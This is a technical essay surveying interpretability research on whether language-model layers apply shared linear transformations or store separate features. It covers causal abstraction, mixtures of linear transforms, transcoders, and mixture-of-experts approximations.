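In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same features were active in all three languages, including features for opposites and for smallness, while other features identified the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the language of each prompt. When they instead replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", it gave the opposite of "hot"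 in each language.

The same edit to the operation therefore works in three languages, which would be unlikely if each language had its own mechanism for opposites. But the languages may share a lookup table of opposites. The features for opposites and smallness jointly activate a feature for largeness, and this could be one entry among many in that table. The experiment is evidence that "small" and "petit" use the same entry, but it is not evidence that "small" and "hot" undergo the same transformation.

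*Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers* (Ferry, Ching and Kawai, 2023) describes how such sharing can arise in small transformers trained to fill in hidden tokens on boards containing simple objects. In intermediate layers, the activations of tokens with related meanings moved close together, so later layers could process them in the same way. Editing these activations changed the networks' predictions. This convergence resembles the folding of the input space, except that it is temporary.

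### Testing a network against an algorithm

Researchers can also start with an algorithm and test whether the network follows it. Causal abstraction does this by copying internal states from one input's run into another's. Suppose a network adds three numbers, X, Y and Z, and researchers hypothesize that it first computes X + Y and stores the result in part of a layer. The stored value should be 3 for 1 + 2 + 3 and 9 for 4 + 5 + 6. If a researcher copies the stored part from the second input into the first, the network should add 9 to the first input's third number, 3, and answer 12. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such interventions in which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

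The stored value rarely corresponds to particular neurons. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, therefore looks for a set of directions to exchange. If the columns of R are k perpendicular directions of length 1, the new activation is

h′ = h_base + R Rᵀ(h_source − h_base).

This replaces the activation's components along those k directions and leaves the rest unchanged. Researchers train R so that the network's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible, then measure the accuracy.

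In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10, which gives 1,000 inputs. They searched for 256-dimensional subspaces in each of its 12 layers. Up to the fourth layer, they could exchange each number separately between inputs. In the eleventh, they could exchange only the complete sum. In the layers between, every hypothesis about partial sums was only partly accurate. X + Y fitted better than the other pairs, probably because the model reads from left to right and can use X but not Z when it processes Y.

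A successful exchange would show that the inputs share some computation. The 100 pairs of X and Y have only 19 different sums, so a network that stores X + Y needs to handle at most 190 combinations with Z instead of 1,000 inputs. But the network could still look up the final answer in a table with 190 entries. Causal abstraction can't rule this out, because it tests which intermediate values a network uses, not whether it processes them with one matrix.

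### Different algorithms for different inputs

Partial accuracy is hard to interpret because if 70% of the exchanges succeed, the algorithm could be roughly right everywhere, exactly right for some inputs, or misleading. Pîslar and colleagues investigate the second possibility by assigning inputs to different algorithms. For instance, a network might add X and Y first for some inputs but Y and Z first for others. A region is then a set of inputs that the network processes in the same way, wherever they lie in activation space.

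To find these sets, they treated each input as a point in a graph. For every pair of inputs, they made the exchange in both directions and weighted the connection 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether neither, one or both exchanges succeeded. For each algorithm, they added the best-connected inputs to a set while the average weight stayed above a chosen threshold. They kept the largest of these sets, removed its inputs, and repeated the process on the rest. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) had used a stricter version, in which every exchange between members of a set had to succeed.

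Inputs that fit none of the algorithms are assigned to the trivial hypothesis that the network produces the answer, which is always accurate but explains nothing. Pîslar and colleagues therefore define the strength of an explanation as the share of inputs assigned to a non-trivial algorithm. A higher accuracy threshold leaves more inputs unexplained, so strength and accuracy trade off. On the addition task, combined algorithms explained more inputs than single ones at accuracies between 90% and 100%, but the difference disappeared at 80%.

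Their second task used 64 logical expressions, such as "not (X and not Y)". A network can evaluate the brackets first, or it can use De Morgan's laws to move the outer "not" inside them. In layer 10, a combination of one hypothesis from each method explained 88% of the inputs with perfect accuracy, while neither hypothesis alone explained half of them.

Part of the improvement comes from selection, because the procedure uses the same exchanges to assign inputs to an algorithm and to measure that algorithm's accuracy. The procedure also lists the inputs assigned to each algorithm without giving a rule for assigning new ones. A stronger test would learn such a rule from the activations of some inputs and use it to predict which exchanges succeed on others. Success would be evidence that the network has a gate between two mechanisms. The networks are also small, and Pîslar and colleagues fine-tuned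 each one for a single task.

### When almost any algorithm fits

DAS allows only linear subspaces, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without this restriction, almost any algorithm fits almost any network. Their main assumptions are that every input has its own activation in each layer and that each layer has, for every possible answer, an activation that produces it. An arbitrary nonlinear map can then label the activations with whatever intermediate values the algorithm needs. After an exchange, the map can convert the new labels into an activation that produces the required answer, so the map carries out the algorithm.

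Their experiments confirm that such maps can be learned. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The hypothetical algorithm identifies the order of the names and uses it to choose "Juana". Nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear maps approached perfect accuracy only on a fully trained model with 410 million parameters.

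Restricting the maps to linear ones makes the test more informative, but the restriction needs a reason. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that there was no known case of a large language model using a nonlinear representation of a causal variable. Sutter and colleagues disagree, citing the number helix among other examples. But the helix lies within a nine-dimensional linear subspace, so a linear method can still exchange it as a whole.

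Even linear maps can produce false results. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a model that correctly matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. One direction in the model controls the verb's number, and another represents the subject's gender but doesn't affect the verb. A researcher who swaps a mixture of the two directions can make the subject's gender change the verb from "is" to "are", although the model never uses gender to choose the verb.

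How far an exchange can move an activation depends on the type of map. Suppose masculine and feminine subjects differ by 2 along the gender direction and by 0 along the number direction. If a researcher exchanges the subjects' values along a single direction between these two, at an angle θ to the gender direction, the activation moves along the number direction by 2 sin θ cos θ, which is at most 1. A rotation therefore fails if changing the verb requires a step larger than 1. A general linear map has no such limit, because it can map the value along one direction to another, multiplied by any factor.

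Sutter, Yao and colleagues found a realistic case in Llama 3.1 8B. When the model adds two-digit numbers, it might use a variable for whether to carry a one. Using a slightly more flexible map than a rotation, they could swap the value of this supposed variable and change the model's answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. But removing the two directions they had found with this map reduced the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This suggests that the model hardly relies on them, though later layers can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

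Several restrictions keep the test informative. Researchers should choose the type of map before they see the results, allow no more flexibility than they can justify, and apply the same procedure to an untrained network as a baseline. The test inputs should differ in kind from the training inputs. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their nonlinear map no longer worked. Removing the supposed variable should also damage the behaviour it is meant to explain.

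*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exchanges alone can also leave it unclear where a network represents each variable, even when the network and an algorithm agree under all corresponding interventions. A stricter form of causal abstraction assigns each variable a separate part of the network. These precautions matter even more when different inputs can have different algorithms, because the researcher then chooses both the maps and the regions. The researcher should make both choices using one set of inputs and measure accuracy on another.

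## Replacing a layer with a small number of gated linear maps

Researchers can search a network for shared transformations, or they can build a substitute layer out of such transformations and train it to copy the original layer. If the substitute copies the layer better than a transcoder of the same size, that is some evidence about how the layer works. The strength of the evidence depends on how they measure size and what else could produce a good copy.

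### Sparse mixtures of linear transforms

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic built such a substitute in 2025. They expected transcoders to need an enormous number of features to capture everything a large model computes, and the table entries for sums such as 6 + 9 were their main example. They call their alternative a sparse mixture of linear transforms, or MOLT. It computes

f(x) = Σ_t φ(e_t · x − b_t) U_t V_t x.

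Each index t labels one transform. V_t reads a limited number of directions from x and U_t writes the result, so U_t V_t is a matrix of limited rank. The vector e_t and the threshold b_t form the gate. The function φ returns zero for most inputs, so only a few transforms contribute to any one output. In the hypothetical layer that translates 50 words, a single transform of rank ten would be enough. An open gate can vary in strength, so the matrix a transform applies is constant across its region only up to a scaling factor.

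Training minimises the error in the layer's output plus a penalty on activity. In its simplest form, the penalty adds up

‖U_t V_t‖_F φ(e_t · x − b_t)

over all transforms, where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Without this factor, the MOLT could avoid the penalty by shrinking its gate values and enlarging its matrices.

The translation example shows which solutions the penalty favours. Suppose the rank-ten matrix preserves the length of each word vector, and an open gate has the value 1. If ten rank-one transforms handle one coordinate each, all ten are active on every word and the penalty is 10. A single rank-ten transform has a penalty of √10, or about 3.2, so merging transforms that are active together lowers the penalty. But a word list, with one rank-one transform per word, has a penalty of only 1. The penalty therefore still favours the list, as it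 does in a transcoder, if the MOLT has enough transforms for every word. Lindsey and colleagues also mention a penalty based on tanh, which would reduce the list's advantage because it levels off at high values and so comes closer to counting active transforms.

A MOLT may contain no table entries even if the original layer does, because its transforms have a higher rank than an entry needs. The best results on Claude 3.5 Haiku came from a mixture that had, for every transform of rank 512, two of rank 256, four of rank 128, eight of rank 64 and sixteen of rank 32. This did better than giving all transforms the same rank, although the researchers did not explore the options fully. Even the smallest of these transforms can read and write 32 directions, while a table entry needs only one, so a MOLT that stored a table would waste most of its parameters.

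A set of 31 transforms in these proportions has a total rank of 2,560, because each of the five sizes contributes 512. If activations have d dimensions, each unit of rank takes 2d parameters and each gate takes about d, for a total of about 5,151d. A transcoder feature takes 2d parameters, so the 31 transforms have about as many parameters as 2,560 features, or 2,576 counting the gates.

### The comparison with transcoders

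Lindsey and colleagues trained MOLTs and transcoders with equal numbers of parameters on the middle layer of Haiku. They doubled both the parameters and the training steps five times, quadrupling the compute each time. At equal L0, the smallest MOLTs had a lower error than the largest transcoders, which used 1,024 times as much compute. The largest transcoders had about 10 million features, so the smallest should have had about 310,000, and the smallest MOLTs about 3,800 transforms.

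The transcoders' error had nearly stopped falling at the largest scales, while the MOLTs' was still falling. If the transcoders' only problem had been too few features, adding more should have kept reducing their error. However, Lindsey and colleagues caution that poor tuning may have caused the plateau.

They also compared Jacobians, this time using the 18-layer model from *Circuit Tracing*. At equal L0, the MOLTs' Jacobians were substantially more similar to the original layer's than the transcoders' were. The similarity fell as the transcoders grew but was more stable for the MOLTs. Neither kind of replacement was trained on the Jacobian, so this is a separate check on the result. The drop in the transcoders' similarity suggests that larger transcoders may rely more on special cases, like the feature for one repeated input in Olah's toy network.

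Lindsey and colleagues describe the results as preliminary and incomplete. No one seems to have independently replicated them, although another group published a closely related method at about the same time.

### Whether equal L0 is a fair comparison

L0 counts active units regardless of their size. The average transform in the mixture has a rank of about 83, so ten active transforms can respond to about 830 independent directions, while ten active features can respond to only ten. The ten transforms also use about 83 times as many parameters as the ten features. The gap is probably wider in practice, because higher-rank transforms tended to be active more often. In the extreme case, a full-rank matrix that is always active has an L0 of 1, the same as a transcoder with a single active feature.

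This difference affects the Jacobian comparison directly. Shabalin and Piotrowski give the highest similarity that any replacement of rank k can reach:

√((σ_1² + … + σ_k²) / (σ_1² + σ_2² + …)).

The σ's are the singular values of the original layer's Jacobian, ordered from largest to smallest. They measure how strongly the layer responds in each of its independent directions. If a layer responded equally in 1,000 directions, a transcoder with 50 active features could score at most √(50/1000), or about 0.22, while fifty transforms of average rank could in principle score 1. Some of the MOLTs' advantage may therefore come from their higher rank, whether or not the layer contains shared transformations.

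Rank does not fully explain the transcoders' scores. Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested keeping only the original layer's most active neurons, as many as the transcoder had active features. Each neuron contributes a rank-one term, so the same rank limit applies. In the late layers of three Gemma models, these neurons still scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders. Better-chosen rank-one units can therefore bring a replacement closer to the layer without higher-rank transformations.

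The fair comparison depends on the purpose. L0 is the number of conditions, such as "this text is in Spanish", that a person must understand for one input. In a transcoder, those conditions are nearly the whole explanation, because each feature always writes the same vector. A transform's output also depends on its input, so if a sparse autoencoder describes that input with 100 features and ten transforms are active, up to 1,000 feature-transform pairs contribute to the output. But someone who wants to understand the whole layer has 3,800 transforms to study instead of 310,000 features.

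Comparing a MOLT and a transcoder at equal active rank would separate the effect of grouping from the effect of extra capacity. For example, researchers could compare a MOLT with ten active transforms of average rank to a transcoder with 830 active features. If the MOLT still had lower error, many directions probably do share a gate in the original layer. A transcoder with that many active features would be hard to interpret but useful as a control.

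### Which transforms made sense

Lindsey and colleagues found the gates about as interpretable as transcoder features. In early layers, many gates responded to particular tokens, while those in middle and later layers responded to more abstract properties of the context. Some high-rank transforms also had simple activation conditions, with one active on full stops and another on Spanish text.

It was harder to find out what the matrices do. The researchers first trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream before and after the MOLT. For each pair of features, they calculated how strongly a transform carries the first to the second:

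(encoder of the later feature) · U_t V_t (decoder of the earlier feature).

These strengths were hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues think this is due to interference, where features that overlap in activation space appear connected even when the connection plays no part in the computation.

They had more success with attribution graphs, which trace the influence of one feature on another for a particular prompt. A MOLT labels each connection with the transforms that carried it. In some cases, the researchers could interpret the computation the transforms performed. But many connections ran through transforms that respond to common words such as "is" or "Assistant", which reveals little about the operation.

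In another case, a feature for France activated a feature for Paris through a transform that also responds to France. If the transform does only this, it is no more general than one transcoder feature. A shared transformation for capitals would also link Italy to Rome and Japan to Tokyo through the same matrix. To find one, researchers would have to study how a transform affects many features across its region instead of one connection at a time.

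A sparse autoencoder leaves part of each activation unexplained. Lindsey and colleagues suggest, but have not tried, using a MOLT in the previous layer to divide that remainder into contributions from feature-transform pairs. Some of these contributions could represent concepts too rare to have their own feature in the dictionary, such as a combination of a common feature and a common operation. This would be a good test of sharing, because a transform would have to give the right result for a combination that no dictionary entry covers.

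### Adding one map for every input

A simpler way to lift the limit on rank is to give a transcoder a single extra matrix that is always active. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, call the result a skip transcoder:

f(x) = W_2 TopK(W_1 x + b_1) + W_skip x + b_2.

TopK keeps the k largest feature activations and sets the rest to zero. W_skip applies the same transformation to every input, so the features only have to produce the rest of the output. Paulo and colleagues believe that this extra matrix keeps the features from redundantly representing a linear map piece by piece.

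They replaced MLP layers in small language models and measured the increase in the loss, the model's error in predicting the next token. In Pythia-160M with 32 active features, the loss rose by 1.23% with a plain transcoder and by 0.73% with a skip transcoder. With 64 active features, it rose by 1.46% and 0.59%, respectively. The plain transcoder should not get worse with more active features, so it may have been trained poorly, and the size of the skip transcoder's advantage is uncertain. For Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, they compared skip transcoders only with sparse autoencoders, which did worse.

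The features remained interpretable. Paulo and colleagues had a language model describe each feature, then tested whether a model could use the description to recognise texts that activate the feature. With 32 active features in Pythia-160M, accuracy was 80.9% for skip transcoders and 78.7% for plain ones.

A linear map can predict much of a layer's output even if the layer has learned nothing. A ReLU neuron with input z computes z/2 + |z|/2. If z follows a normal distribution with mean zero, the linear part, z/2, accounts for about 73% of the variance in the neuron's output. The same should hold for the whole output of a wide ReLU layer with random weights, but the share is much smaller in a layer with gated neurons. A successful skip connection is therefore evidence of a learned transformation only if it does better than it would on an untrained layer.

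The extra matrix may also improve a replacement in ways that don't affect what the model predicts. Shabalin and Piotrowski built a replacement from a layer's most active neurons, followed by a trained linear map. Adding a skip connection lowered the output error but didn't bring the model's predictions closer to the original model's. So lower output error doesn't always mean that a replacement has captured more of what matters. The main comparison between MOLTs and transcoders measured only output error.

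Skip transcoders would also be a useful control for MOLTs. If adding one matrix to a transcoder closed most of the gap with a MOLT, the MOLT's advantage would come mainly from an operation that all inputs share. If a large gap remained, much of the advantage would come from the gates, and the layer would be more likely to treat different regions differently.

### Full-rank maps with shared parameters

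Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, developed the method that appeared at about the same time as MOLTs. They point out that a transcoder with K active features can only produce outputs in a K-dimensional space, which may be too small to copy a layer accurately. Their mixture of decoders uses full-rank maps instead:

f(x) = Σ_n a_n W_nᵀ z, with z = φ(Eᵀx).

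The vector z contains the activations of a hidden layer as wide as the original, and all of its neurons may be active. The gate values a_n are sparse, so only a few of the maps W_n contribute to each output. Oldfield and colleagues call each map an expert.

Separate full-rank matrices would be far too large. For GPT-2, the smallest model in the study, they used 21,490 experts on 3,072 hidden neurons and 768 output dimensions, which would require about 51 billion numbers. The experts therefore share one matrix D, and each adds only a list of scaling factors, c_n, with one factor per output dimension:

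W_n = D diag(c_n).

The whole replacement then has 37.7 million parameters, the same as the transcoder used for comparison. Each W_n has the same rank as D as long as none of its scaling factors is zero.

Oldfield and colleagues trained 108 replacement layers of various kinds for four language models with up to 3 billion parameters. At equal sparsity, the mixtures of decoders reproduced the original layers' outputs more accurately than either plain or skip transcoders. The mixtures performed about as well as the other methods on 34 tests of whether single units track a property of the text and can steer what the model writes.

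These results say less about shared transformations than the name suggests. With the shared matrix, the formula becomes

f(x) = (Cᵀa) ∗ (Dᵀz),

where the rows of C are the lists c_n and ∗ multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The second factor is an ordinary MLP layer of the original width, and the active experts only rescale its outputs. If every scaling factor came out as 1, the replacement could copy the original layer exactly. The L0 counts the experts but not the thousands of hidden neurons that produce z, so this kind of replacement can appear sparse and accurate whatever the original layer does.

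The maps also act on z instead of x. Because z is already a nonlinear function of the input, inputs that activate the same expert need not undergo the same linear transformation. Each map in a MOLT acts directly on the input, so MOLTs are closer to the idea of one transformation applied across a region of inputs. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that limiting the rank also makes transforms narrower and more interpretable, but they say more work is needed to compare the two designs.

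### Hidden mixtures of experts

Many recent language models have mixture-of-experts layers, which contain many small MLPs and a gate that selects a few of them for each token. Boix-Adsera (2025), in *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM*, proposed that ordinary MLP layers behave approximately like mixture-of-experts layers. He proved one theorem about when this approximation is impossible and another about when it works.

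The negative theorem applies to normally distributed inputs with equal variance in all d dimensions, which therefore have no sparse structure. The function to copy is f(x) = x. The mixture activates k of its m experts on each input and weights them equally. If the active experts contain fewer than d/2 neurons in total and there are at most e^(cd) possible combinations of active experts, for a certain constant c > 0, then the average squared error always exceeds another positive constant, however large d is.

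For a group of inputs that activate the same experts, the output depends on fewer than d/2 directions, so it can't capture differences in the remaining ones. The mixture could avoid this only if each group hardly varied in those remaining directions. Each group would then cover so little of the space that the mixture would need more combinations of experts than the theorem allows. The result depends on the total number of active neurons, not the number of experts. A single full-rank linear map, which falls outside the theorem, computes f(x) = x exactly.

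The positive theorem assumes that every input x has a length of at most 1 and combines at most k feature vectors from a dictionary of m. Any k vectors in the dictionary must be nearly perpendicular to one another, and γ measures how far they are from exactly perpendicular. For any matrix A, some mixture of m experts, each a single linear neuron, then computes Ax with k experts active and an error of at most γ times the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector.

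The proof assigns one expert to each feature. If the v_i have length 1, expert i computes

k A v_i v_iᵀ x,

and the gate opens the k experts whose features make up the input. Each active expert has a weight of 1/k, which cancels the factor k. The sum of their outputs is

A(v_1 v_1ᵀ + … + v_k v_kᵀ) x,

where v_1 to v_k are the active features. When the features are exactly perpendicular, this equals Ax.

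Boix-Adsera notes that for random directions, γ shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. But it also grows with the number of active features. For 50 random directions in 1,000 dimensions, the worst-case error is about half the length of the input, so the theorem guarantees little accuracy at realistic sizes. The theorem also leaves open how the gate finds the active features. Boix-Adsera points out that sparse autoencoders do this in practice with a linear map followed by a top-k selection.

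The construction shows why a good fit by a sparse mixture is not evidence against features. The function in the theorem is a single matrix applied to every input, so it is a clear case of a shared transformation. Yet the mixture that copies it has one expert per feature, and each expert writes a fixed vector, A v_i, as a transcoder feature does. The mixture is sparse because the inputs are sparse, not because the original layer is divided into experts.

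The theorem extends to certain polynomials, in which features can interact. The experts then need more than one neuron each, and the number grows in proportion to the complexity of the interactions. This version comes closer to using units larger than single features, but it still assigns one expert to each dictionary vector.

### Real activations and a Gaussian control

Boix-Adsera tested the proposal on the middle MLP layers of Pythia-70M, Gemma-3-270M and Pythia-410M. He collected about 4 million activations from Wikipedia articles and trained two kinds of student networks to copy each layer. One was an ordinary, smaller MLP. The other had 10,000 or 100,000 experts with one neuron each, plus a small shared MLP that was always active. As a control, he repeated the training on normally distributed inputs with the same mean and covariance as the real activations.

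On real activations, the mixtures copied the layers much better than ordinary MLPs with the same number of active neurons. In the two larger models, they sometimes matched ordinary MLPs with eight times as many active neurons. On the artificial inputs, the mixtures had no significant advantage.

Counting active neurons favours the mixtures, as L0 does. A mixture with 100,000 experts has about 24 times as many experts as the Pythia-410M layer has neurons (4,096). This extra capacity is not enough by itself, because the same mixtures gained nothing from it on the artificial inputs used as a control. Their gain on real activations depends on some structure beyond the mean and covariance.

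The control can't show what that structure is. Sparse features would give the mixtures an advantage, but separate clusters of activations, like the regions Shafran and colleagues mapped, might do the same. Common tokens in similar contexts also repeatedly produce similar activations, and experts could specialise in those. Researchers could test whether the original layer matters at all by giving it random weights and repeating the test on real activations. If the mixtures kept their advantage, it would come from the inputs alone. The positive theorem suggests they could, since it holds for any matrix A.

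The always-active shared MLP improved the results. With 256 active neurons in Pythia-70M, a purely sparse mixture left 2.97% of the variance unexplained, compared with 2.28% when half of the active neurons belonged to the shared MLP. This design looks like the arrangement Jarvis and colleagues found in small networks, where one pathway is open in every context and others in only some. However, a purely sparse mixture could in theory do at least as well, so Boix-Adsera attributes the difference to easier training.

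### Language models with single-neuron experts

Researchers can also build a language model from gated linear units at the start, so that they know exactly how its layers work. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, replaced every MLP layer with a large pool of linear neurons. A gate scores all the neurons and selects the eight with the highest scores. The layer then computes

f(z) = Σ_i g_i w_i^out (w_i^in · z),

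where the sum runs over the selected neurons and g_i is the score of neuron i. The full layer adds up several such pools. Each pool applies a matrix of rank eight at most, and the matrix depends on which neurons the gate selects and on their scores.

Schug trained models with up to 4 billion parameters at four levels of compute. At equal compute, models with the new layers had lower perplexity (a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token) than models with standard layers. In the largest models, each token used less than 0.1% of the new layers' parameters.

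These layers need only one nonlinear step, the selection of neurons. Adding the usual nonlinear function to each neuron made the models worse. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, it raised perplexity from 18.2 to 20.6 with the best of three common functions and to 21.1 with ReLU.

These models show that rank-one units are enough for good language modelling. Lindsey and colleagues found that ranks from 32 to 512 worked best, but they were copying a layer that had already learned its own way of computing. Schug's models learned to work with small units from the start, so the two results do not conflict.

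The design also resembles current models. A standard gated neuron, with activation σ(g)u, has the form of a rank-one MOLT transform, with σ(g) as the gate and u as the linear reading of the input. Oldfield and colleagues similarly describe gated layers as mixtures of rank-one experts. A mixture of gated linear maps can therefore copy such a layer exactly if it has one map per neuron. It is still an open question whether far fewer maps are enough, which would require groups of neurons to share a gate.

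Schug's design lets researchers look for shared transformations directly, because two tokens that select the same neurons with similar scores are multiplied by nearly the same matrix. Two tokens that share six of their eight neurons have matrices with a cosine similarity of about 0.75, by the same estimate as for activation patterns. A shared transformation would be a group of rank-one units that the gate repeatedly selects together.

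Schug looked for such groups in a small model trained on children's stories. Character names used similar groups of neurons, and after the second layer, pronouns used groups similar to those for names. For the word "dog" in a new story, the closest matches included other animal words, such as "cat" and "mouse". The word "wore" had no close match. Schug also reports that changing the selected groups affected how the model recalled facts.

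Names and animals may have similar matrices simply because their activations are similar, so an untrained gate would again be the right baseline. With this model, researchers could easily run a stronger test by changing a neuron that helps process "dog" in one story and checking whether the outputs for "cat" and "mouse" change in the same way.

### What a close copy shows about the original

An accurate replacement shows that a description of a certain size can reproduce the layer's outputs on typical inputs. If a few thousand gated matrices are enough, then the layer's behaviour has regularities that a list of separate features captures less efficiently. This is information about the function the layer computes, but not about its mechanism, because the neurons could produce the same outputs in a different way. Olah and *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*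 both showed this for transcoders in toy networks.

Olah points out that replacing one layer at a time limits how much the mechanisms can differ. He compares this to two sorting programs, which probably use the same algorithm if they must agree on the contents of memory after every step. This limit doesn't help much with the question here, because a list and a matrix can both produce the right answer in a single step.

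Jacobian similarity is a stricter criterion than output error, but it is risky as a training target. Olah found that transcoders trained on it can score well by using features with large weights but such high thresholds that they are barely active. These features add little to the activity penalty but strongly affect the Jacobian. The high scores of MOLTs don't have this problem, although they still depend partly on rank.

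Tests on layers with known mechanisms would show how strongly a MOLT's advantage supports shared transformations. *Sparse Transformer* provides one such layer, whose output is a sum of separate vectors. Researchers could train a MOLT and a transcoder on that layer and on one built from a few gated matrices. If the MOLT did better at equal L0 on both layers, its advantage on Haiku would not help decide between the two descriptions. If each replacement did better only on the layer that matched its design, the Haiku result would be strong evidence for shared transformations.

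Researchers could also train both replacements without any text about certain countries, then compare them on text about those countries. A transform that performs a general operation should still give accurate outputs, while the transcoder would lack features for the excluded countries. The original model would need to have been trained on text about these countries, so that the layer being copied still processed them normally.

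Even a transform that passed this test would describe only what the layer does, not how it does it. The next step would be to find the original neurons whose combined weights approximate U_t V_t and check whether their gates open together on the transform's inputs. If changing those neurons altered the outputs throughout the region as the transform predicts, the layer would contain the shared mechanism.

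## What the network's own weights show

A replacement layer can contain structure that the original lacks, because its designers choose its type of unit in advance. Transcoders consist of rank-one features, and mixtures of linear transforms consist of gated matrices, regardless of the layer they copy. The original weights don't depend on that choice. In any linear region, a layer's matrix is a sum of rank-one terms, one for each active neuron, so researchers can start with the neurons. The layer combines separate features if its neurons work independently, but it may contain shared transformations if groups of neurons always work together.

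### Transcoder features that match single neurons

Although many neurons respond to unrelated inputs, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a large share of the transcoder features in use are close copies of neurons. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder points in nearly the same direction as one neuron's input weights and its decoder points in nearly the same direction as that neuron's output weights. Both cosine similarities had to be at least 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the analysis. Such a match is very unlikely to occur by chance, because in 2,560 dimensions even the best of 20,000 random directions would rarely exceed 0.1.

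A gated neuron has two sets of input weights, so its input direction needs a definition. Its activation is σ(g)u, where g = w_gate · x and u = w_up · x. When g is large and positive, σ(g) is close to g, and the activation is about gu. The gradient, which is the direction in the input to which the neuron responds, is then about

u w_gate + g w_up.

If u equals g, the gradient points along w_up + w_gate, and if u equals −g, it points along w_up − w_gate. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count each neuron as two features, one for positive and one for negative activations, whose decoders point in opposite directions. The match between g and u can be rough. If g is twice as large as u, and the two weight vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the gradient still has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with their sum.

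A strongly active gated neuron is therefore close to a gated map of rank one, since it responds mainly to one input direction and always writes along one output direction. It scales differently from a fixed matrix, because doubling the input doubles the matrix's output but quadruples gu.

Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. With a threshold of 0.7, neuron features made up 4% to 31% of the dictionary in the second half of each model's layers. They made up 14% to 59% of the active features in those layers, and more than half in seven of the transcoders. In 11 transcoders, their share of the active features was higher in the second half of the model than in the first.

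The share may also grow with model size. With a threshold of 0.6, two thirds of the way through each Gemma 3 model, neuron features accounted for 58% of activations in the 1-billion-parameter model, 64% at 4 billion, 74% at 12 billion and 83% at 27 billion. But all four transcoders have about 262,000 features, while the number of neurons per layer rises from 6,912 to 21,504, which leaves fewer features for anything other than single neurons in the larger models. The trend also depends on the measurement. With the stricter threshold, averaged over the second half of the layers, the shares were 48%, 53%, 43% and 55%, in the same order.

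Neuron features also recur when researchers repeat the training. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting weights. One pair used dictionaries of about 260,000 features, with 64 active at a time. About 20,400 features appeared in both transcoders, and 12,600 of these were neuron features. Increasing the dictionary size to a million raised the number of shared features to only 22,000. The layer has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 counting both signs.

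The Jacobian gives a more direct comparison with the layer. The transcoder's Jacobian is a sum of one rank-one term per active feature, so the researchers could separate the neuron features' contribution from that of all the other features. The neuron features alone had a similarity of about 0.3 to the MLP layer's Jacobian, the same as the whole transcoder, while the other features together had a similarity of about 0.05.

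However, a similarity of 0.3 is low. Even with the best rescaling, the transcoder's Jacobian accounts for only 9% of the squared length of the layer's Jacobian. Most of the layer's response to small input changes lies outside both groups of features. A better transcoder with equally few active features could not recover much of it, because the best matrix of that rank scores only a little higher than the layer's own most active neurons. The missing part is spread over many directions. It could be noise that doesn't affect later layers, or a high-rank operation that many weakly active neurons perform together.

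Replacing a layer with its most active neurons and a trained linear map kept the model's predictions closer to the original's than replacing it with a transcoder did. This suggests that the weaker neurons matter little for predictions. But in Gemma 3 4B, the pruned layer did badly without the map, which multiplies every output by the same matrix. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a few separate neurons are enough.

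### Separate neurons can share an operation

Matching transcoder units to neurons can't show whether a network applies one transformation across a region or combines separate features, because each transcoder unit is rank-one. Suppose ten neurons apply a rank-ten matrix to every animal word. A transcoder could copy each neuron with its own unit, and we would count ten separate features even though the neurons always work as a group.

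The neurons that perform addition in Llama 3.1 8B look like such a group. Feucht and colleagues traced addition to 28 neurons in layer 18. These neurons write into a 16-dimensional subspace, and their responses repeat with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Shabalin and Piotrowski then found that, in three transcoders, most of the features that write to this subspace match one of the 28 neurons, and only those features strongly affect the answers. Each of these features matches a single neuron, but the periods suggest that the neurons work together to perform an operation on circles, as neurons do in small networks trained on modular addition.

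The researchers found a similar pattern in how Gemma 3 4B tracks its position in a line of text. Some transcoder features are active only around a certain number of characters from the start of the line. In layer 20, seven of the eight clearest examples each follow the response of a single neuron. When averaged by position, the activations in the middle layers form a smooth spiral, and each neuron covers a stretch of it. No one has shown whether the layer handles the whole spiral with one operation, and a list of position features would look the same either way.

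### What single neurons leave out

Neurons explain transcoder features poorly near the start of a model. In Gemma 3 4B, neuron features account for almost none of the activations in the earliest layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest this may be because early neurons respond to more unrelated inputs, which makes them less useful to a transcoder.

Transcoders also represent specific concepts that no single neuron represents. The researchers tested 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", in the first six layers. For each pair, they selected the one feature and the one neuron that best detected it, then looked at the text that activated each most. In Gemma 3 4B, that text contained the pair for 75.6% of the transcoder features and none of the neurons. The figure also depends on how the transcoder was trained. For Qwen 3 4B, it was 21.7% with one type of transcoder and 2.6% with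 another.

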